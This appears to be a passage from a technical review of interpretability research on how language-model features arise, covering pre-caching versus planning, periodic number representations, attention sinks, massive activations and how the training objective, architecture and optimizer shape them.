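### From Q(w) to influence

Rofin and colleagues argue that, near the final weights, Q(w) is approximately the feature's pre-cached influence divided by its direct influence. They consider a model that matches the finished one except that the feature's strength at one position is off by Δ. They then compare how strongly the direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient would push that strength back toward its value in the finished model.

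Let r be the residual stream vector at that position, and let g be the gradient of a loss with respect to r. For the direct part, the loss is that of the next prediction. For the pre-cached part, it is the sum of the later losses. Let J be the matrix that records how each coordinate of r responds to each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient on the weights is Jg, and the gradient of the feature mismatch is ΔJw. The influence is their inner product:

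influence = Δ wᵀ(JᵀJ)g.

Removing the feature from the finished model shifts r along w by the same Δ, which changes the loss by about

change in loss ≈ Δ wᵀg.

The two expressions differ only by the matrix JᵀJ. In the appendix, Rofin and colleagues move this matrix outside the inner product, as if it were a single number. A number would cancel when they divide the pre-cached influence by the direct one, but JᵀJ is a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix in Gemma 2 2B, where 2,304 is the dimension of the residual stream. The step is exact if w is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, meaning that the matrix rescales w without changing its direction, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

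The matrix matters because the same weights produce many features, so an update that changes one direction in r usually changes others too. For example, take two dimensions with Δ = 1, w = (1, 0), and a JᵀJ with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If the direct gradient is (1, 0) and the pre-cached gradient is (1, 2), removing the feature changes both losses by 1, so the estimated ratio is 1. But the direct influence is 1 and the pre-cached influence is 2, so the true ratio of pre-cached to direct is 2. If the pre-cached gradient were (1, −2), the true ratio would be 0 and the estimate would still be 1.

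A researcher could test the step for a given feature by multiplying w by JᵀJ and checking whether the result points in the same direction as w. This takes one forward and one backward derivative pass, without writing out the matrix. Until someone does this for many features, Q(w) is better understood as a measure of what a feature does now than as an estimate of influence.

The argument also assumes that the model fits the data perfectly. If it does, the average rise in loss from removing a feature equals the KL divergence, so the divergence measures how much the feature was helping. Real models make errors, and removing a feature can correct one. Suppose the true probabilities of two tokens are 60% and 40%, the model gives each 50%, and removing a feature moves its predictions to 60% and 40%. The loss falls by 0.020, but the KL divergence is still positive, at 0.020. A feature's influence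 can therefore be negative even though Q(w) cannot.

Even a sound estimate would describe only the region around the final weights, so it could not have shown, for example, that pre-caching began to build the story-position feature only partway through training. Q(w) also leaves out the shared part of the gradient, which seems to have contributed most to the features for useless squares in Othello.

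### Extreme ratios in Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues calculated Q(w) for the latents of an SAE trained on layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they searched Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, for texts that activate it strongly, and discarded texts that were too similar. They set the latent to zero at the token where it was most active, measured the effect within a window of ten later tokens, and averaged Q(w) over the texts. They dropped latents whose removal had little total effect, which left 14,565 of 16,384.

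Many of the latents with the highest and lowest ratios concerned code. The highest ratio, 13,711, belonged to a latent for class and method definitions, and the lowest, 0.002, to one for web-page code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. The ten lowest also included a latent for the article "An" and another for articles and determiners before nouns. These two are plausible direct features, since an article helps a lot in predicting the next word but little in predicting the tenth.

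To test the pattern, the team had one language model classify the descriptions that another had written for the latents. They counted a latent as formal if its description concerned code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to Q(w) in each group, treating its logarithm as normally distributed. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.63 for formal latents and 1.23 for the others, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5.1 in Q(w) for formal latents and 3.4 for the others.

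Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks need pre-caching, for instance to track a program's structure. That fits the high ratios but not the low ones. A simpler explanation for some of the high ratios is that many tokens in code are almost certain, such as an opening bracket after a function's name. Removing a feature before such a token barely changes the next prediction, so the denominator of Q(w) is close to zero. If the later changes add up to 1, a ratio of 13,711 means the next prediction changed by only 0.00007. A few such texts can dominate a latent's average. Comparing code and prose only at tokens that are equally hard to predict would show how much of the pattern remains.

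The ten-token window, however, misses effects that come much later. For example, a latent that records a variable's name might matter 200 tokens later, and Q(w) would miss that. The removal method also adds some noise. According to the appendix, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector, so unless the comparison run also used a reconstruction, part of each measured change comes from the SAE's errors.

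The team also ran a steering test that did not rely on the written descriptions. They added each latent's direction, multiplied by 10, to the residual stream at every position and generated 64 samples of 20 tokens without a prompt. Steering produced more code and punctuation than average with high-ratio latents, but not with low-ratio ones. When the team split the latents by how much code each produced, the spread of Q(w) was 1.48 in the upper half and 1.43 in the lower. For punctuation, it was 1.52 and 1.35. The test gives some independent support for a link between formal text and high ratios, but the link is much weaker than the descriptions suggest.

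### Features that predict later tokens

If pre-caching is the main reason a model's activations can predict tokens several places ahead, latents with high Q(w) should be especially useful for such predictions. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps on general text from the Pile. Each map takes the residual stream vector at one position and predicts a token up to five places further ahead, using Gemma's own output layer. They found the directions each map relies on most, then measured how close each latent's direction was to the space those directions span.

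Closeness correlated negatively with the ratio Q(w) at every distance Rofin and colleagues tried, so latents with high ratios seemed to contribute less to predicting later tokens than those with low ratios. The researchers call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the idea that what helps with the current prediction also helps with later ones.

The evidence is weaker than that, partly because Q(w) is a ratio. For example, a latent whose removal changes the next prediction by 0.5 and later predictions by 0.5 in total has a Q(w) of 1. One whose removal changes them by 0.01 and 0.1 has a Q(w) of 10, although its later effect is only a fifth as large. The negative correlation could arise because influential latents tend to affect the next token as well. That would still fit the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that latents with little immediate effect are unimportant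 later. Correlating closeness with the total later effect alone would be a more direct test.

A pre-cached feature also does not have to predict any later token by itself. In the sine task, for example, one stored sine is a poor predictor of a sum of ten. A linear map from a single position would predict little from that sine, or from a feature that becomes informative only in combination with later text.

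### Evidence that models plan

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes a line of verse. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

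In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. The paper tests this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Ablating such features made the model worse at choosing "an". In models that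 had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activation by five often corrected the mistake. The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

The results for rhymes were more mixed. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line moved the rhyme to a new sound about 40% of the time in the larger Qwen-3 models, so these models planned forward. They did not clearly plan backward, since the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

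Maar and colleagues found planning more widely, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines ending in two different sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line led towards it.

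The intervention worked in all the models when applied at the last word of the first line, but only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 responded strongly when it was applied at the line break. The difference matters because editing the last word changes the model's representation of a word it has already processed. Later positions can retrieve that word when predicting a rhyme, even if the model has not already determined how the line will end. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mostly affected predictions near the end of the second line.

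*Where's the Plan?* makes the same distinction by replacing a model's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing them at the line break produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in those models too.

Two other studies looked at Gemma 2 2B, the model for which Rofin and colleagues calculated Q(w). Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the model the line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final word, which suggests that the model improvised the rhyme.

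Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a stricter test with pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. Replacing one poem's activations with the other's at the following line break, in every layer, produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. In a separate test, inserting a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made the next line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but did not produce the corresponding rhyme at the end of the line. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, not as a refutation.

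But Nainani and colleagues found planning in the same model when it wrote code. In one task, the program had to sort a list by the second element of each entry. A latent at the word "sorted" promoted the digit 1, which the code needs later to pick out that element. When the latent was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, a latent active just before the first line of code promoted the later word "sort", and suppressing it changed the next token.

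### Whether planning contradicts breadcrumbs

A planned word can be a breadcrumb. The "accountant" features help predict "an" immediately and "accountant" one word later, so the loss on the next token favours them directly. A feature like this could have a low Q(w) and still meet both conditions for planning. Similarly, people who write rhyming verse choose earlier words to reach the rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. With backward planning, the next-token loss therefore favours a plan wherever the plan affects the next word.

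The "rabbit" features are harder to explain this way. They are active at the line break, but the word they are known to influence, "like", is the fourth word of the next line. Neither "like" nor "rabbit" is the next word the model predicts at the line break. Unless the features also help choose "His", which is the next word, the signal that favours them at that position is pre-cached or shared. The latent at "sorted" in Gemma 2 2B is similar because the comma it affects comes three tokens later.

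The findings conflict only if we read the breadcrumbs hypothesis as a claim about every feature. Wu and colleagues used it to explain most of the performance of small models on ordinary text, and found signs that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. The clearest cases of planning at a line break fit that pattern, since they come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. Rofin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language models' ability to predict later tokens does not come from implicit planning. Their evidence covers one layer of a small model, on general text where there is often little to plan. Calculating Q(w) for the features of planned words, at the positions where the model uses them, would connect the two lines of research directly.

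### From present effect to origin

The effect of removing a feature from a finished model doesn't settle how the feature arose. If predictions get worse, restoring the feature would usually lower the loss, so it is reasonable to suspect that the same loss helped to build it. But the test can miss part of the gradient, as it does in the earlier network with a single trainable weight, a. After training, a is 1, and setting the internal value h₁ to zero leaves the first prediction at 0 and changes the second from 3 to 2. Because only the later prediction changes, the test correctly implies that the direct part of the gradient contributed nothing to the growth in h₁. It can't detect the shared part, which produced two thirds of that growth.

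If a had started at 1, both predictions would have been correct from the beginning, so the gradient would have been zero and training would never have changed the weight. The finished network would be identical, so no experiment on the final weights alone can distinguish a feature that training built from one that was there at the start.

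## Changing the data, architecture or optimizer while keeping the objective

Researchers can also train several models on the same objective, next-token prediction, while varying the data, architecture or optimizer, and check whether the same feature forms each time. If two models predict equally well and only one has the feature, the objective alone can't explain the feature.

As with the myopic Othello model, the comparison is less informative if the altered model predicts worse, because it may simply have learned less. Changing the data also changes which predictions minimize the loss, and therefore the best possible model, even though the formula for the loss stays the same.

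### Periodic patterns in numbers

Language models' embeddings of numbers contain patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. They looked for repetition with a Fourier transform. If e(n) is the embedding of the number n, and N = 1,000, the transform at period T is

F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi n/T), summed over all n.

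The squared length of F is the power at that period. A spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours. A spike at 10 means that something in the embeddings tends to repeat every ten numbers, as the last digit does.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. They also appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model. The counts are presumably periodic because people write round numbers more often than others. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only how common each number is.

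A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read off the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ is a percentage here, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For last digits, a κ of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

### Why a spike is not enough

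Fu and colleagues prove that a probe can't beat chance if the embeddings have no power at period T or its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). They also prove that, however large the power is, there are embeddings on which no linear classifier does more than slightly better than chance.

This is because power measures only the distance between averages. If we group the numbers by last digit and average the embeddings in each group, the total power at period 10 and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the average squared distance of these ten averages from the overall average. It does not depend on how widely the embeddings in a group scatter around their own average.

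The proof uses an embedding that is a single number with two parameters:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n).

For example, e(27) = 7A + 2B. Only A affects the power at period 10 and its harmonics, so with A fixed at 5, changing B leaves that power unchanged. If B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear classifier can separate the last digits perfectly. If B is 50, the formula reduces to 5n, which puts the numbers in their ordinary order. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

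With B = 50, however, there is no visible spike, because the embedding is a straight line, whose power changes smoothly from one period to the next. A better illustration is an embedding e(n) equal to the last digit of n plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The power at period 10 is then typically more than 20 times that of its neighbours, but no classifier can be expected to identify the last digit correctly more than about 14% of the time.

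The other half of the theorem also needs a qualification, because a linear classifier can separate odd from even numbers better than chance without any power at period 2. Suppose every even number has the value 0, while a third of the odd numbers have the value −2 and the rest have the value 1. Both averages are 0, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies five-sixths of the numbers as odd or even. The theorem still holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe the team used, because when the group averages are equal, logistic regression minimizes its loss by ignoring the embedding.

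### What the number features depend on

To find out what makes last digits readable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They altered the numbers in the text or limited how much of it a model could use at once.

| Training condition | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers within reach of each other | 77.2 |
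| At most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random | about 0 |

The spikes remained after every change. Even the random replacement preserved them, because it drew each new number according to its frequency in the original text.

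In the swapped condition, each text received a run of consecutive numbers from other texts. This preserved the usual sequences of numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words, and the probe's accuracy fell from 87% to 36%. The surrounding words therefore matter a great deal, but numbers also provide information about each other. κ was 28.8 when the model had only the links between numbers, and 45.0 when it had only the links between words and single numbers. These add up to 73.8, less than the original 85.4, so the drop from removing one source does not measure that source's contribution. Isolating each number also shortened the text the model could use around it, which may account for part of the drop to 45.0.

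The architecture also mattered. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. Both learned last digits nearly as well as the transformer. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had larger spikes than the transformer, but its probes stayed at chance. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's κ to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even numbers.

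Recurrence is therefore not the obstacle. But the original LSTM had no residual connections, and deep networks without them are hard to train, so it may have been a poor language model in other ways too. It also had 101 million weights outside its embeddings, compared with 189 million in the transformer. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

The effect of changing the optimizer from AdamW to Muon depended on the architecture. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, while Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

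| Architecture | κ with Muon | κ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The probe reads the embeddings, which AdamW still updated in the Muon runs. Muon must therefore have affected them indirectly, by changing the layers their gradient passed through. Each optimizer also used only one learning-rate setting, so better tuning might narrow the gaps.

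### Addition and the tokenizer

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 700,700, the model must compute 456 + 700 = 1,156, write 156 and carry the 1. Each output token is a sum that wraps around to 0 after 999, and the remainders of such sums follow simple rules. With every optimizer the team used, the models developed spikes at the expected periods, and probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

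When no sum exceeded 999, each number was a single token and nothing had to wrap around. The spectrum now varied with the optimizer and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. But this task has only about 500,000 different problems, and the models went through them about 1,000 times. Some memorized the answers without learning to add, which could also explain the missing feature.

A second experiment kept the task fixed at six-digit addition and changed the tokenizer. The periodic features appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it made most numbers single tokens. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, although the second tokenizer's vocabulary has far more number tokens, so the model presumably trained on each one much less often.

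The features also depended on the number base. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15. Models trained in base 16 learned none. The proposed explanation is that 10 and 15 split into factors that share no divisor other than 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), which lets a model break the problem into smaller independent ones, whereas 16 can't be split this way. This fits the results but doesn't explain why the base-16 models didn't learn at least the remainder after division by 2. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd or even, so wrapping around should have encouraged that feature.

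Larger models trained on ordinary text are less restricted by base 10. In eight existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. Probes for remainders modulo 7 were at or near chance in all but the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, where κ was 84.4.

### Symmetry in word statistics

Swapping numbers shows that the surrounding text matters, but not why it leads to one geometric arrangement rather than another. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the arrangement of months, years and places from the statistics of text. In language models, the months lie on a circle and historical years on a curve.

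They start with word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. The inner product of two words' vectors approximates their association,

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ),

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs overall.

An example with the four seasons shows how a circle can result. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves 1, 0 and −1. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for spring, summer, autumn and winter, have these inner products and are evenly spaced on a circle. The only assumption is that the association between two seasons depends solely on how far apart they are.

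Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and prove the general result. For a repeating cycle, the coordinates of the embeddings are sines and cosines. If association falls off exponentially with distance, the size of the nth pair of coordinates is proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly it falls off and the whole cycle has length 2. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half as large as the first. The first pair goes around once a year and forms the circle, while the later pairs add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve instead. The predicted shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

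The team then deleted all the associations between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because many other words carry information about the season. (The analysis left out "May", which is also a common verb.) "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", for example. A researcher who removed only the sentences that mention two months, and still found the circle, might wrongly conclude that word statistics have nothing to do with it.

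The proof covers only word embeddings. For large language models, the evidence is that the shapes match, which is weaker than evidence from changing the training text and seeing the shape change. Language models also use context, which fixed word vectors can't do. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. The LSTM's spikes show that a probe can't always read the property of interest from a regular pattern, so the circle needs a separate test.

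### Why attention collects on the first token

Number and month features follow patterns in the text. Another common pattern in language models has little to do with what the text says. Each attention step consists of several heads, which attend to earlier tokens independently of each other, and many of them attend mostly to the first token whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In Llama 405B, the first token receives almost 80% of all attention on a typical prompt, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

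The usual explanation starts with softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. If sⱼ is the score for token j, its weight is

exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ), summed over all the tokens the head can attend to.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even if no token is relevant. For example, suppose a head should act only after an apostrophe. If there is none and all ten available tokens have a score of −10, each still gets a weight of 10%, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. To add almost nothing, the head has to put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token is convenient for this because it is the only one available at every position.

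Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this by adding 1 to the denominator:

exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(sₖ)).

With ten scores of −10, the weights now add up to 0.0005, so the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output close to zero. The team trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters both ways. The first token received the most attention in 53% of head-position pairs with ordinary softmax and in 2% with the new formula. The models predicted text about equally well, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 22.9 with ordinary softmax and 22.7 with the new formula.

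In another model, the first ten tokens could all attend to each other. The fifth token became the attention sink, which supports the idea that the first token normally becomes the sink because every position can attend to it.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found no attention sinks in models with up to 1 billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up to 1. Softmax alone does not produce sinks, however, because in models with softmax they appeared only between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and disappeared when there was too little training data.

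*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a model with softmax attention needs a sink to do one particular task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at a position marked by a trigger, and zero at every other position. Suppose a single-layer model puts a substantial part of its attention on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger. To output zero, it must reduce the content of those tokens to almost nothing, but then that content is also missing when the trigger arrives and the model has to compute the average. It must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token, which has no content. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer and at some position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, can do the task perfectly without a sink.

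The theorem holds for any optimizer, since it concerns what softmax attention can compute. It doesn't show that predicting ordinary text requires this behaviour, although some heads in real models seem to work this way.

### Whether sinks serve a purpose

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit how much information passes between tokens. Each attention step mixes the vectors of different tokens, and over many layers and a long text, too much mixing could make the vectors nearly alike. A head that attends to the first token contributes little to the mixing.

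They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts the text and serves as the sink. They also examined an attention head that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the starting token. The starting token's value vector was the smallest they measured for that head.

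This is good evidence that a model trained with a sink uses it, but not that a model needs one. Removing the starting token takes away something the other weights have adapted to, whereas a model trained without sinks can adapt to their absence. The paper also argues that because sinks are widespread and result from gradient descent, they must do something important. Saphra warned against this inference, since training can also leave behind by-products.

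In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) made the more direct comparison by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changing one design choice at a time. They also recorded the largest activation, because the first token's residual stream often contains a few extremely large values, known as massive activations.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
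|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The gate is a number, computed from the current residual stream, that can reduce a head's output. Adding it removed most of the sinks without making prediction worse. Gates that didn't depend on the current context left most of the sinks in place. This suggests that sinks substitute for a gate, and that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because heads benefit from being able to output almost nothing but don't need a sink to do so if the architecture offers another way. The altered softmax of Kaul and colleagues fits this account, because the added 1 works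 like an invisible token with a score of 0.

Heads also needed enough dimensions to form sinks. When Sun and colleagues reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8, only 4.1% of heads formed a sink. However, those models predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 11.3.

The last row of the table reports a different kind of experiment, in which the team left out the loss on early positions, where little context is available. Sinks became much rarer. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads attend to nearby words by letting them ignore distant ones. But leaving out part of the loss changes the objective as well as the mix of context lengths.

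### Extreme activations and the optimizer

A massive activation is a feature in the sense of a direction whose strength tracks a property of the text, here mainly whether a token comes first. Sun and colleagues found that it arises because the first token can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to the same fixed operation in every text. This pushes the token's vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously. In the models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The tokens that didn't produce one in first position were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

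*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and links them to that layer's weights and normalization. Normalization divides each vector by its length before the next block uses it. If one coordinate is 4,000 and the others are around 1, the result is nearly the same vector whichever token came first. Later heads can then easily detect that vector and direct unused attention to it. As the table shows, though, sinks can form without this mechanism.

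The optimizer also affects extreme values. Kaul and colleagues measured them with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for a normal distribution and about 1,000 if one of 1,000 values is far larger than all the others. All five of these models used the altered softmax and a simplified normalization layer.

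| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The two gradient-descent models were trained eight times as long as the others. The one without momentum still predicted much worse, so its kurtosis could be low only because it had learned less. The one with momentum is more convincing evidence, because it had the lowest perplexity in the table and almost no outliers.

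Unlike gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp give each weight its own step size. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, about (1, 1) times the learning rate. If we describe the same two weights in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, gradient descent makes the same move as before, but Adam moves the original weights by about (1.41, 0) times the learning rate. Adam therefore gives the individual coordinates a special status that the loss doesn't. OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed to test this idea, applies a fixed random rotation to the gradients, runs Adam and rotates the result back.

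OrthoAdam removed the outliers without much effect on prediction, but only when softmax and LayerNorm were also changed. Kurtosis was still 323 with ordinary softmax and 188 with the usual LayerNorm, so Adam is not the sole cause. Kaul and colleagues considered another possible cause, which is that ordinary normalization layers learn a separate scale for each coordinate. When they used a single scale for all coordinates and kept Adam, kurtosis fell from 230 to 140, which is still high. That test kept normalization in place, so it can't show whether the outliers depend on normalization itself.

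*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) removed a transformer's standard normalization layers to test whether they contribute to outlier features. To keep training stable, the new design scaled down what each block adds to the residual stream and normalized only the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched an ordinary transformer's perplexity of 13.9, while its kurtosis, a measure of outliers, was up to 10,000 times lower. The paper also found that outliers depend on large step sizes for individual weights, and that an optimizer without separate step sizes for each weight reduces them.

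Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S²D*, argue that outliers are an artifact of long training with AdamW. They compared three image models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in the more extensively trained ones. But the models also differ in their training data, and language models don't clearly follow the same trend. When Sun and colleagues doubled the amount of training text, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

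Massive activations may also have a function that matters only during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that when many positions attend to the first token, their gradients all flow back to it. A very large vector weakens these gradients, because normalization divides by the vector's length. A change that acted only on the gradients substantially reduced the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. If this explanation is right, massive activations exist partly because they keep training stable, and studying only their effect on the finished model's predictions would miss this.

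### Several solutions to the same objective

Next-token prediction rewards an attention head for contributing little when it has nothing useful to add, but it doesn't determine the mechanism. With softmax, training usually produces an attention sink. With a gate, it produces a different mechanism that predicts equally well. The architecture therefore affects how the model meets a need created by the objective. Similarly, the optimizer affects whether a model has extreme activations, even among models with nearly the same loss.

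The number experiments support a weaker version of this conclusion. Altering the text changes what there is to learn, so the models trained on altered text were not different solutions to the same problem. The LSTM had the same text and objective as the transformer, but it may have been a worse model overall. The models trained with Muon and AdamW come closer to being different solutions to the same problem, although the comparison would be more convincing if they had the same loss.

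Models with the same average loss can also differ in how much worse they get when stored at lower precision. He et al. stored small models' weights and activations as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. In an ordinary transformer trained with Adam, perplexity rose from 16.0 to 63.4. In a model designed and trained to avoid outlier activations, it rose only from 14.71 to 14.87.

Finding the same feature in many well-known models is weak evidence that next-token prediction requires it, because Llama, Qwen and similar models share most of their architecture and much of their training method as well as their objective. For example, attention sinks appear in nearly all of these models, but adding a gate to each attention head removes most of the sinks.

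## Comparing models trained on different objectives

Ideally, researchers would find out what next-token prediction contributes to a model's features by changing the loss while keeping the data and architecture fixed. They have come close with diffusion language models. During training, these models learn to restore hidden or altered tokens in a passage using the text on both sides. To write, they start from a fully corrupted passage and restore it over many steps, rather than writing from left to right.

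### Two diffusion models with different losses

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compares MDLM and SEDD, two diffusion models with 124 million parameters each. Both use the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on the same web text. MDLM's loss measures how well the model guesses hidden tokens, while SEDD's measures how well it estimates the relative probabilities of different versions of the text.

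Zhou and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 5 to 7 of each model. They looked for latents that separate positive from negative film reviews, sports news from business news, and formal from informal writing. For each property, they took the 50 best latents in each model and matched every MDLM latent with the SEDD latent closest in direction. The matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, and none exceeded 0.125. They conclude that the training objective is the main influence on the features' geometry.

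That conclusion doesn't follow, because two copies of MDLM trained from different random seeds would probably have equally unrelated directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√768 = 0.036, and the best of 50 random candidates averages about 2.25 times that, or 0.08, so the directions in the two models are no more similar than random ones. The loss doesn't determine which direction represents positive sentiment. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, every feature's direction changes but the predictions stay the same (apart from some details of normalization). To isolate the effect of the loss, the team would need a pair of models with the same loss and different seeds.

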